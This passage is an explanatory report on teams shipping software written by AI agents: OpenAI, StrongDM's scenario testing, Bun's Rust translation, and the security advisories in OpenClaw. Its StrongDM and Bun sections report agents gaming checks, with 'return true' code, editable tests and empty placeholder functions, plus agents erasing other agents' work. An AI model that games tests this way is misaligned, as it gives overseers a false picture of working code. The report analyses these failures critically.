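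The team also built Symphony, a system that gives each open ticket its own agent. *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026), the Filipino version of a post that OpenAI published in late April, reports that some teams at the company merged six times as many pull requests within three weeks. But the engineers could no longer correct an agent halfway through a task, and some results were wrong. They responded by adding more checks instead of repairing the results by hand. People still reviewed the results, but a review could consist of watching a video of the new feature, which is a poor way to find security flaws even though it works well for judging the interface.

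Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (June 2026) reports that output rose from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per week to 70. The starting figure seems to be a mistake, because Lopopolo's own post gives 3.5 a day. If so, output rose about fourfold rather than twentyfold. At the new rate, seven engineers would merge 490 pull requests a week, a third of what the team merged in its first five months. Some of those would be small repairs by the clean-up agents. People rated these repairs with a thumbs up or down, and the agents used the ratings in their next round.

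OpenAI has since applied similar methods to a product with much higher stakes. In a talk reported in InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), Brian Yang described how Codex agents built the ChatGPT advertising product with no human-written code. The team used several layers of tests and reviewed pull requests in batches. Yang listed slop and unsafe agent actions among the failures, and advised other companies to adopt the approach gradually. Tibo Sottiaux, the head of Codex, says every pull request at OpenAI now goes through an AI security scan that can block the merge, as 龙's *Codex主管Tibo* reports in Chinese.

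### StrongDM and the "return true" problem

The OpenAI team could tolerate some mistakes because it was building an internal app. StrongDM's three-person AI team was building software to manage people's permissions across services such as Slack and Google Drive, where a mistake could expose confidential files. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the team's two rules, which bar people from writing the code and from reviewing it.

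The team started in July 2025 and soon found that its agents could not get far without tests. When it added tests, the agents took shortcuts. McCarthy's example is code that consists of little more than `return true`. In access-control software, that might look like this:

```python
def can_open(user, document):
    return True

def test_owner_can_open():
    assert can_open(owner, document)
```

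The test checks that the owner of a document can open it. The function passes, but it also lets everyone else open the document. A second test that checks that a stranger is refused would catch this. An agent could then write code that refuses only that stranger. It could also change the test, which is in the same codebase as the function.

The agent could see and edit all the tests, so adding more of the same kind would not solve this. The team therefore started writing "scenarios", which describe how a person would use the software from start to finish. A scenario might follow a new employee who asks for access to a finance folder, receives it, changes departments and should then lose it. The team often stores scenarios outside the codebase. Machine-learning researchers withhold some data from a model during training for a similar reason, to see whether it has learned a general pattern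 or only memorised the examples.

### Satisfaction scores and simulated services

Much of StrongDM's software itself contains AI agents, which may act differently each time they run. A single pass or fail therefore means little. The team runs scenarios many times and has a model judge each run. Its measure is

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs

If 50 scenarios run 20 times each and 970 of the 1,000 runs satisfy the judge, satisfaction is 97%. This average can hide a serious failure. If the software never removes a departing employee's access, that one scenario fails all 20 times, but satisfaction can still be 98%. For security software, a team would need to check each scenario's results and decide which scenarios must never fail.

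The real Slack and Google Drive limit how often a program can send requests, which would make thousands of test runs impractical. The team therefore had agents build imitations of six services: Okta (which handles employee logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. With these, the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, describes a demonstration he saw in October 2025, in which simulated employees joined the imitation Slack and requested access to other systems.

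The team saves the hours that people would spend on review, but all this checking is expensive. McCarthy thinks a team should spend at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models. Willison puts that at about $20,000 per engineer per month and finds the method far less interesting if it really costs that much.

McCarthy gives no satisfaction scores or failure rates and does not say how much of StrongDM's commercial product the team wrote. The account also includes little about whether the code stays easy to change. McCarthy believes that agents on long tasks have built up correct work rather than errors since a new version of Claude 3.5 appeared in October 2024. SlopCodeBench suggests otherwise, since newer models passed fewer tests at later steps. StrongDM's agents may do better because they get feedback from scenarios, but no published results show this.

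### What 1,000 clean runs can show

Suppose a team runs 1,000 scenarios and sees no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because rare failures might not have come up. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.003

If the software failed in 0.3% of runs or more, the team would have at most about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Statisticians would therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. When no runs fail, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

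| Clean runs | Failure rate is probably below | Time needed at 3,000 runs an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 20 minutes |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 33 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 6 weeks |

At a failure rate of 0.3%, a service that handles 100,000 requests a day could fail 300 times a day. Establishing a lower limit takes much longer, and the limit applies only to the version that the team tested. If agents change the program dozens of times a day, that version will have been replaced long before a six-week test ends.

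The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If all 20 runs of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, 1,000 runs across 50 scenarios provide little more evidence than 50 independent runs, and the limit rises from 0.3% to nearly 6%. If no scenario involves an employee with two accounts, the team learns nothing about such employees, however many times it repeats the test.

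Reusing scenarios during development weakens the result further. Willison describes agents that constantly ran the scenarios against systems under construction. If agents keep changing the code until every scenario passes, a clean result partly reflects code fitted to those scenarios, even if the agents never see them. The team would need fresh scenarios for an unbiased estimate. If the judge also misses half of all failures at random, the limit doubles to 0.6%, and the calculation is useless for any kind of failure the judge always misses.

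None of this applies to attackers, who choose their inputs deliberately. The unsafe database query from the section on security tests works for every ordinary ID, so it could pass a million realistic runs. But an attacker who finds just one input that makes it return everyone's records can use that input every time. Scenarios with simulated attackers would help, but they cover only the attacks that a person or model comes up with. Formal proof can cover every possible input, but only for properties that someone has stated precisely.

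### When models write the code and the checks

At StrongDM, models write the software, build the imitation services and judge the results. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that this is circular. A person who tests someone else's work brings different assumptions and makes different mistakes. If the same kind of model writes and tests the software, it may overlook the same things in both jobs.

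How much this matters depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a first check catches 80. A second, equally good check would leave four if it were independent of the first, but all 20 if it had exactly the same blind spots. Real models are probably somewhere in between. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested usually found the flaw when asked to check their own vulnerable code, so a model can often recognise a mistake it has just made.

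McCarthy does not answer the objection directly. Jay Taylor, who created the imitation services, comes closest to doing so in comments that Willison quotes. Taylor tested each imitation with popular, publicly available client libraries, the packages that programmers normally use to connect to the real service, and aimed for complete compatibility. If an imitation of Okta sends dates in the wrong format, a library made for the real Okta will probably fail to read them. The team can therefore check the imitations against code that its own agents did not write.

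It's a good but partial answer for the imitation services. A library can reveal a badly formatted response but may not reveal that the real Okta takes a minute to block a dismissed employee while the imitation does it at once. Compatibility tests also don't check the model that judges satisfaction, or StrongDM's own software. A team could reduce the remaining overlap by using models from different companies, having people write the most important scenarios, or comparing the software with an older program that already works. Bun's developers could do something close to the last of these when agents translated their code, by running its existing test suite on the translation.

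### Who is responsible for code nobody read?

The Stanford article argues that the law is not ready for software made this way and identifies three gaps, the first of which is liability. If an access-control system fails because of an error in code that no one saw, the blame could fall on the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product.

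The second gap is in disclosure. A vendor could truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the software, that other agents tested it against imitations of the customer's services, and that its satisfaction score was high enough. The customer could not judge that claim, because no industry standard defines a sufficient score. The third gap is in contracts. Vendors still sell software "as is", with the same disclaimers they used when people wrote and reviewed it. According to the article, a confident vendor could instead offer a warranty based on satisfaction scores or on how many scenarios it tests, but none is known to do so, partly because insurers have no way to price the risk.

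These are real problems, but the article goes too far in concluding that no regulatory framework addresses this way of making software. It does not discuss the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. The Act places its main duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. It makes no exception for code that a model wrote, so a company can't pass these duties on to its agents or to the model's supplier.

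The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess and document a product's security risks and release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They will also have to test and review its security regularly and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Breaking the main requirements can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

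The Act lists software for managing privileged access, meaning access to a company's most sensitive systems, as an important product. Its makers may assess their own compliance only if they follow recognised standards or certification schemes; otherwise, an outside body must do it. This could affect Delinea, which sells such software and now owns StrongDM. Delinea (2026) announced in January that it had agreed to buy StrongDM, three weeks before McCarthy published the team's rules. It completed the purchase on 5 March, according to *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026). If Delinea sells the factory's software in the EU under its own name, it will be responsible for code that the original team did not read.

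The Act requires security reviews but doesn't require a person to carry them out or read the code, so a manufacturer could try to comply with scenarios, scanners and AI review. The ban on known vulnerabilities also does little about flaws that nobody has found, although the duties to assess risks and run tests make it harder for a manufacturer to avoid looking for them.

One set of duties has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A team that has never read its code would have to work out what went wrong within those deadlines, probably by asking the agents that wrote it.

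## Bun: a million lines translated in eleven days

Bun runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on it. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, Sumner works there, and the agents ran mainly on a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5. The main account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), therefore comes from someone with an interest in the project's success. But it describes several mistakes in detail, and outsiders can check parts of the story because Bun's code is public.

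### Why leave Zig?

A program borrows blocks of memory from the computer and must return each one exactly once. If it doesn't return them, its memory use grows until it slows down or crashes, which is called a memory leak. If it returns a block but keeps using it, it may overwrite something that another part of the program has stored there. Attackers can sometimes exploit this mistake, known as use-after-free. JavaScript has a garbage collector, which reclaims memory once nothing refers to it, while Zig leaves the job to the programmer. Bun's Zig code constantly handled JavaScript objects, so its developers had to keep track of both systems at once.

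Sumner lists 13 bugs the team fixed in a single release, including four use-after-free bugs and five leaks. A strict style guide might have prevented some of them, but only if reviewers enforced it.

Rust gives much of this work to the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Each block of memory normally has one owner. Rust frees the block automatically when the owner goes out of use, and code that tries to use the block afterwards doesn't compile. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner thinks translating them by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no time for other work, and that the team would never have done it.

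### From three files to 1,448

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. The guide was about 600 lines long, according to Gergely's Pragmatic Engineer newsletter article, *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* It let agents rearrange code to satisfy the Rust compiler, as long as they left a note where they had done so. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a second file.

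Before starting on all 1,448 Zig files, Sumner tried the method on three. One agent translated each file, two others reviewed the translation, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in separate sessions, so they didn't see the translating agent's reasoning, and their only job was to find reasons the code was wrong.

The full run went wrong within two minutes. The agents were sharing one copy of the repository, and some ran commands that set aside or erased other agents' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the work among four copies of the repository, with 16 agents on each. At their fastest, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked yet.

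The agents then had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix. Told to get the code to compile, some replaced the failing functions with empty placeholders, a shortcut similar to StrongDM's `return true`. Agents also began writing long comments to justify workarounds. As at OpenAI, Sumner corrected the process instead of the code. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

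The last step was to pass Bun's existing test suite, which on Linux contains about 60,000 tests with 1.39 million assertions (single checks that something is as expected). In the first run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 were still failing. Sumner merged the translation on 14 May, eleven days after starting, once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. The agents had not skipped or deleted any tests, and Sumner checked by hand that the tests were running. The merge added 1,009,272 lines. At Anthropic's list prices, the work cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of Zig.

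### What the AI reviewers caught and what Sumner read

One of the bugs the reviewers caught involved libuv, an outside library that Bun uses on Windows. When Bun asks libuv to close a connection to another program, libuv stores the connection's memory address and finishes closing it a moment later. The translated code passed libuv the address, but Rust automatically freed the memory at the end of the code block, before libuv had finished. libuv would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time. Rust's automatic clean-up would have caused the kind of error that the translation was meant to prevent. The code compiled because the compiler can't check what libuv does with the address.

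Sumner read the porting guide and the file on memory, and spent most of the eleven days monitoring the agents' output. To review the merge, Sumner checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real differences between the Zig and the Rust, and read "a lot of the code" in both languages side by side.

Sumner doesn't say how much that was, but it can't have been close to the whole translation. At 500 lines an hour, reading a million lines would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. By the standard in the first section, most of the translation was probably unreviewed when Sumner merged it, although a person had read parts of it and the instructions behind all of it. In *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), the blogger AkitaOnRails defends the process as serious engineering, citing the guide, the trial run and the successive checks. That seems right, but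 even a careful process doesn't remove the need for evidence about the code it produced.

### Nineteen regressions

The best-known critic is Andrew Kelley, who created Zig. Kelley is not neutral either, since Sumner used to give Zig's foundation $60,000 a year and the two projects fell out. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, admits having doubted that AI could do the translation at all, but also asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch mistakes in a million lines of "unreviewed slop" when it had missed so many bugs in the Zig code.

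The tests only had to show that the new version behaved like the old one, not that Bun was free of bugs. The Rust compiler would catch many of the memory errors that the tests had missed. A mistake could still get through if the code compiled and no test covered the difference in behaviour. By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one), all of which the team had fixed.

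Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but does different things. One of them concerned hot reloading, a feature that updates a web page while a developer edits its code. In simplified form, the two versions were:

```text
Zig:   assert(add_file(path) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(add_file(path) == expected)
```

Both lines appear to add a file to a list and check that it is in the expected place. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program has to run `add_file` before it can check the result. In Rust, `debug_assert!` runs only in debug builds, which programmers use to look for faults. The compiler removes it from release builds, along with everything inside the brackets, including the call to `add_file`.

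Users of the release build therefore had a list with a file missing, and some pages built with React, a popular web library, failed with an error when they reloaded. A programmer who tried to reproduce the fault in a debug build would have found that everything worked. The safe translation does the work first and checks it afterwards:

```text
index = add_file(path)
debug_assert!(index == expected)
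```

Putting necessary work inside an assertion is a bad habit in any language, and Kelley had already complained about "abuse of assertions" in Bun's Zig code. This human shortcut had been harmless until the translation made it a bug.

Another regression came from unfinished work. An agent had filled in the number 64 as a temporary value, with a comment saying that a later phase would replace it, and nobody did. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached. These projects then hit an old bug from the Zig code that made the program write just past the end of a list. The Rust version stopped with an error, but the Zig version could have silently corrupted memory on Mac and Linux, where the team had built it without the checks that catch this.

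Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes. In one test, the old version used 6.7 GB of memory after packaging the same project 2,000 times, while the new one levelled off at about 0.6 GB. Both counts come from Sumner and date from before the general release, when far fewer people were running the new code.

### 13,365 unsafe blocks

Rust's protection is weaker in blocks of code marked `unsafe`. These blocks can contain operations that the compiler can't check, such as following a memory address from a C++ library. The programmer is responsible for getting them right. Bun will always need some of these blocks because about a fifth of its code is C++ and it relies on several C and C++ libraries.

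A week after the merge, an AI-generated audit from Bun (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that about 9,300 could be replaced with safe code and about 4,000 had to stay, many of them at the boundaries between Rust and other languages. Anyone can check the total by running the same text search. The split is less reliable, because only the figures for the four most common patterns come from examining blocks, and the rest are estimates. For those four, two AI classifiers worked independently and a third judge settled their disagreements.

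The audit also found functions that were labelled safe but weren't. Such a function is worse than an unsafe block that works, because a programmer could follow all of Rust's rules, call it and still corrupt memory. The audit recommended fixing these functions first, although doing so would not reduce the number of unsafe blocks.

Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, argues that the number of unsafe blocks suggests the rewrite failed to deliver memory safety. But the rewrite looks better when compared with the Zig version. Zig doesn't label unsafe code, so anyone looking for dangerous memory operations had to consider the whole program. By July, about 4% of Bun's Rust code was inside unsafe blocks, most of them a single line long, which gives auditors a much smaller area to search first. However, a mistake in one block can corrupt data that safe code relies on, and the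 total had barely changed almost seven weeks after the audit, when Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`.

### Security reviews and fuzzing

*Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), an unofficial log of changes to Bun, records that developers patched 36 reachable security issues in the week of the merge. Some of these may have been old flaws that the agents copied from the Zig code. By 8 July, Anthropic's Claude Code Security had reviewed the new code eleven times, and the team had dealt with its findings. Sumner doesn't say how many findings there were or how serious.

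The team also began continuous fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Bun uses coverage-guided fuzzing, in which the fuzzer keeps any input that reaches code no earlier input reached, then changes it further. It might start with the valid text `{"a": 1}`, delete the last bracket, repeat the first one ten thousand times and eventually find a combination that crashes the program.

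Bun's fuzzers run continuously on all of its parsers, the parts that read formats such as JavaScript, CSS and JSON. When a fuzzer finds a bug, Claude writes a pull request that reproduces and fixes it, and a person reviews the result. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 pull requests. That is encouraging for the parsers, which handle a lot of untrusted text. But a fuzzer that looks for crashes doesn't detect incorrect output, and fuzzing the parsers would not have revealed the missing file in the hot-reload list.

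Sumner writes that the team was fuzzing other parts of Bun around the clock before the translation. Kelley disputes this. He remembers calls in which the Bun team said it wasn't fuzzing anything. Both could be right if they are describing different times.

### The August release and after

The eleven days ended with the merge, but Bun's users waited another 14 weeks for a finished release, about six weeks longer than Sumner had promised in June. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that the $165,000 doesn't seem to cover the test servers or the work after the merge, and suggests that the total was approaching $800,000 by late July. That estimate assumes spending continued at $10,000 a day, which is a guess, but the true cost must be well above the $165,000 usually quoted.

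| Version | Date in 2026 | What it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4.0 | 20 August | Over 2,900 issues; first release in Rust |
| 1.4.1 | 4 September | 202 issues, including an insecure default |
| 1.4.2 | 5 September | Two regressions, a hang and two rare crashes |
| 1.4.3 | 10 October | 166 issues |
| 1.4.4 | October | Included fixes from October's security advisories |

The insecure default affected how Bun checked that it was connected to the right server. According to the release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026), Bun could check the server's certificate against a name from the request's `Host` header instead of the name in the web address. If an application copied that header from a user, the user could choose which name Bun checked.

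These releases don't show how many defects the translation caused, because they also fix old bugs and some new ones with other causes. One regression fixed in *bun v1.4.2* (Dylan, 2026) came from version 1.4.1, released the day before. October's security fixes included an updated decoder for Brotli, a compression format. The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python and Other* (2026) describes a flaw in that decoder that also affected Node.js, Bun's main rival. The flaw was in a library Bun uses, so the agents' translation of Bun's own code neither introduced nor fixed it.

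At the end of October, *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) warned customers of the hosting company Trigger.dev about an unresolved regression in how Bun makes HTTP/2 connections, which affected some Google Cloud software. The translation may not have caused this either, since the team had separately rewritten Bun's HTTP/2 code for the same release. Users also have to deal with deliberate changes. *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (エンジニアノート, 2026) describes four things that broke when a Japanese developer upgraded, all of which were fixed by changing the developer's own code or settings.

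The improvements are just as hard to attribute to the translation. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the busiest copies of Claude Code now use 10% of a processor instead of 24%. The team credits changes to memory allocation and garbage collection, which it might have been able to make in Zig. Trigger.dev measured 41% less memory per container, but it had also stopped using Node.js to run its own code in those containers.

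The clearest outside evidence comes from Prisma, a database company that runs its customers' applications on Bun. It compared the last Zig release with an early Rust build on a program that repeatedly read the same stored file. On the Zig release, memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 reads and kept growing until the system killed the program. On the Rust build, it peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 reads.

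Prisma also pauses idle applications and wakes them when someone visits. After a pause, the old version treated dead database connections as if they still worked, so new requests waited forever. The Rust version recovered. Prisma launched a public test of its service on this early build, and the service has been generally available since August, according to a September update. The update has no new reliability data, but Prisma evidently didn't find problems serious enough to hold back the launch. Prisma claims only that the Rust version did better on the failures it had tested, and says people still need to audit the unsafe code and review the translation.

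Anthropic took a bigger risk by moving Claude Code to the Rust version on 17 June, two months before Bun's own release. Willison (2026) confirmed the move in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside an installed copy. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. With so many users, serious faults in common uses would probably have been found quickly, though rare faults might not have been.

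### Is Bun now a black box to its own developers?

Critics worry that the people who maintain Bun no longer know what is in it. Piirainen describes the project as a test of whether agents can take over a codebase while a person mostly directs them instead of reading the code, and would have preferred "disciplined, human-understood Zig". Sumner replies that anyone who understands the old code also understands the new code, because the agents kept its structure, names and comments. Sumner shows one function in both languages, and the two versions are nearly identical line by line. Prisma's engineers found the Rust version easier to contribute to than the Zig they had been patching.

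Sumner has the better argument about the code as it stood in May. A developer who knew where Bun handled file uploads in Zig could find the same function in Rust and recognise it, so the translation probably created much less comprehension debt than a million lines of new code would have. But familiarity can also mislead. The two lines that broke hot reloading look almost the same, and someone who knew the Zig well might have been especially likely to assume the Rust did the same thing.

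Sumner's argument also gets weaker as the code changes. The team plans to rewrite the literal translation in more natural Rust, which will look less like the Zig its developers know. Most pull requests now come from AI agents, or "Claude prompting Claude", as Sumner has put it. Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests from the project's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, a rise of about 67 a day. By mid-August the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests in total. Piirainen counts 15,800 commits by the bot in a month, compared with 790 by Sumner, although many of the bot's may never have reached the main codebase. If people merge pull requests without reading them, Bun could still become a black box, mainly because of those changes rather than the translation.

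### What made this case favourable

The agents had a test suite they had not written. It was in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it could run on either version of Bun without translation. StrongDM's team, by contrast, had to write its own scenarios for a new product. Even a very large suite leaves gaps, as Bun's developers recognise. They later added a port of Microsoft's type checker, a tool that looks for mismatched data in TypeScript code, and the port passed all 51,210 official checks. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) says that such tests "aren't enough" for so complex a program, so the team also deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and compared the port's error messages with the original's.

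The agents also had a finished design, in which people had already decided how to divide Bun into parts and what each function should do. An agent that was unsure could check the original Zig code, and a reviewer could compare the translation with it. The agents in SlopCodeBench, whose programs became more tangled with each new feature, had to make their own design decisions.

Sumner, who was in charge, was also an expert. He had written the first version of Bun in a year, starting by porting another program by hand, line by line. That experience helped him decide to translate everything at once and notice when agents were taking shortcuts. Gergely likewise concludes that a team needs a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work.

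Few teams have all of these, and Bun has them only for the code it translated. When agents add a new feature, they have no Zig version to copy, and the tests may be written at the same time as the feature.

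## OpenClaw: hundreds of security flaws in an AI-written program

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on its user's own computer. It takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can read messages, open files, control a web browser and run commands. When Peter Steinberger started building it in November 2025, his AI agents had no old program to copy and no existing test suite. By mid-May 2026 the project had published 602 security advisories. Steinberger has said that he doesn't read much of his code, but the count would probably have been high even if he did, because the program is popular and can do so much.

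### How much of the code did Steinberger read?

According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's February 2026 interview, *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger made about 6,600 commits in January, with four to ten agents working at once. That is about one commit every four and a half minutes of a sixteen-hour day, too many for anyone to read closely. He ran the tests on his own machine and, if they passed, put the changes straight into the main codebase. When something broke, he asked an agent to fix it instead of undoing the change.

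StationLM's *#491*, a page of quotations from the same interview, includes his remark "I don't read the code". He immediately narrowed this to "the boring parts of code", meaning parts that only convert data from one form to another. According to show notes reproduced by Versolexis, for an interview he gave when the program was still called Clawdbot, he no longer reads most of the code he ships.

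He told Fridman that he does look at code from outsiders, because it could be malicious. He also chose the features and discussed the design with his agents. An experienced person therefore directed OpenClaw, but by the standard in the first section, much of its code was unreviewed.

The project soon grew well beyond one person's work. Willison (2026) counted 10,000 commits from 600 contributors by 15 February. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports more than 80,000 commits by 26 August. In a May post quoted by Reece (2026), Steinberger described running about 100 Codex agents to review every pull request and issue.

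### Counting the flaws

Someone who finds a flaw normally reports it to the maintainers privately. The maintainers close invalid reports. For valid ones, they fix the flaw and publish an advisory, and the flaw may later get a CVE number. Published totals for OpenClaw differ mainly because they count different stages of this process. The most consistent series counts the advisories the project has published on GitHub.

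| Date in 2026 | Advisories published so far | New advisories per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February | 73 | 4.3 (since 31 January) |
| 28 February | 223 | 12.5 |
| 15 April | 470 | 5.4 |
| 30 April | 535 | 4.3 |
| 15 May | 602 | 4.5 |

The figures up to 15 April come from *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026). The total for 30 April comes from Steinberger's post on the OpenClaw blog, *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, and the last figure comes from *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

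By 30 April the project had received many more reports, 1,309 in total, and had closed 746 of them as invalid, including 95 of the 109 that their senders had labelled critical. In a talk that spring, summarised in AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, Steinberger gave earlier totals of 1,142 reports and about 469 published advisories, which fit the table.

CVE records lagged behind the project's own advisories. AKAOMA's *openclaw CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026) listed only five on 15 February, when the project had already published about 70 advisories. Radical Notion's *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* later listed 401. The number of listed CVE records therefore rose about eightyfold while the number of advisories rose about eightfold, partly because the CVE catalogue was catching up. Some lists can also count a flaw twice. GitLab's *GHSA-r2c6-8jc8-g32w* (2026), for example, is a withdrawn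 duplicate of another advisory.

Zhang and colleagues recovered the vulnerable code for 446 advisories, most of which were of medium or low severity (12 critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low). Radical Notion found public instructions for exploiting 11 of its 401 entries, and none of the 401 appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. That is somewhat reassuring, although the agency may never learn of attacks on personal computers. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 15,000 OpenClaw installations where known flaws could have let attackers run their own commands.

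### How one link could hand over a computer

CVE-2026-25253 is one of the best-known flaws. It involved OpenClaw's gateway, the part that passes messages between the chat apps, the AI model and the computer. The owner manages the gateway through a web page, and the browser stores a token, a secret string that lets the page log in. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes the attack, which went roughly like this:

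1. The owner clicks a link that an attacker has prepared. It opens the management page and includes a setting called `gatewayUrl`, the address of the gateway to use.
2. The page accepts that address without checking it.
3. The page connects to the address as soon as it loads and sends the token, which the attacker's server records.
4. The attacker uses the token to log in to the owner's real gateway, changes its safety settings and runs commands on the computer.

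Owners who had set the gateway to accept connections only from their own computer were still vulnerable, because the attack worked through the browser on that computer. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

In simplified form, the repair added one step:

```text
Before:  read the gateway address from the link
         connect to it and send the token

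After:   read the gateway address from the link
         ask the user to confirm the address
         connect to it and send the token
```

OpenClaw released this fix in late January, shortly before the flaw became public. SonicWall notes that the prompt stops simple one-click attacks, but a user who confirms an unfamiliar address without thinking could presumably still lose the token.

A security reviewer reading the code would probably have noticed the flaw. Miggo traced it to a function called `applySettingsFromUrl`, and a reviewer who saw that name would ask what happens if a stranger writes the link. Suwansathit and colleagues describe two other places where OpenClaw accepted a gateway address without restriction, so a reviewer would have had several chances to spot the pattern.

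An ordinary reviewer might well have missed this flaw. Taking a setting from a link and connecting automatically are both convenient, and the page logs in by sending a token. A reviewer would see the danger only by following the address from one piece of code to the next. Reviewers in the Microsoft study from the first section rarely commented on security.

### The same mistake on many platforms

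OpenClaw lets its owner list the people whose messages it should obey. Chat platforms typically give each user a permanent ID and a name the user can change. OpenClaw's code for several platforms accepted a match on either. On Nextcloud Talk, a stranger could change their display name to "alice" and then give orders to an assistant that was supposed to obey only Alice.

Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories with this cause, on platforms including Telegram, Discord and Google Chat. Each platform had a separately written check, and they argue that one shared function would have prevented all 13. This is a real example of the problem shown by the five upload checks in the section on duplicated code.

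The tests did not catch the problem. One Telegram test confirmed that the program accepted messages from people whom the owner had listed by username. After the fix, the same test checked that the program blocked those messages. Someone who read both the code and the test might still have approved them, because accepting usernames was the intended feature. A reviewer had to know that a Telegram username can pass from one person to another to see the problem.

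Of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classified, 121 concerned the gateway, 119 the connections to chat platforms and 77 the filter that controls which commands the assistant may run. Many of the filter's flaws came from one assumption, that the text of a command reveals which program it will start, so the advisories describe fewer than 470 independent mistakes.

Standard security scanners would have caught only a minority of the flaws. Zhang and colleagues tested two widely used static analysis scanners on the vulnerable code behind 217 advisories published from April onwards. Semgrep Pro gave a warning in the right file for 21.7% of the advisories and CodeQL for 13.8%. These figures may be too high, because a warning about something else in the same file counted as a success.

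Extra rules written for this kind of program raised the rates to 66.8% and 75.1%. But when the researchers ran the tools with these rules on the whole codebase, which had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files by June, 44 of the 50 warnings they checked were false alarms. Studies that use general-purpose scanners to measure flaws in AI-written code, including several described earlier, may therefore miss many flaws of this type.

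### The repair effort

Steinberger writes in his post that handling five advisories a year was annoying but fifteen a day "breaks the process". Few reports came with a useful fix, and many seemed to come from AI agents. The maintainers still had to inspect each one because they couldn't trust a model to settle every case.

Some of the reports of flaws found by AI were good. In February the security company AISLE announced that it had become the largest source of OpenClaw security disclosures. Fort wrote in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that millions of people were running the program but very few were auditing it for security.

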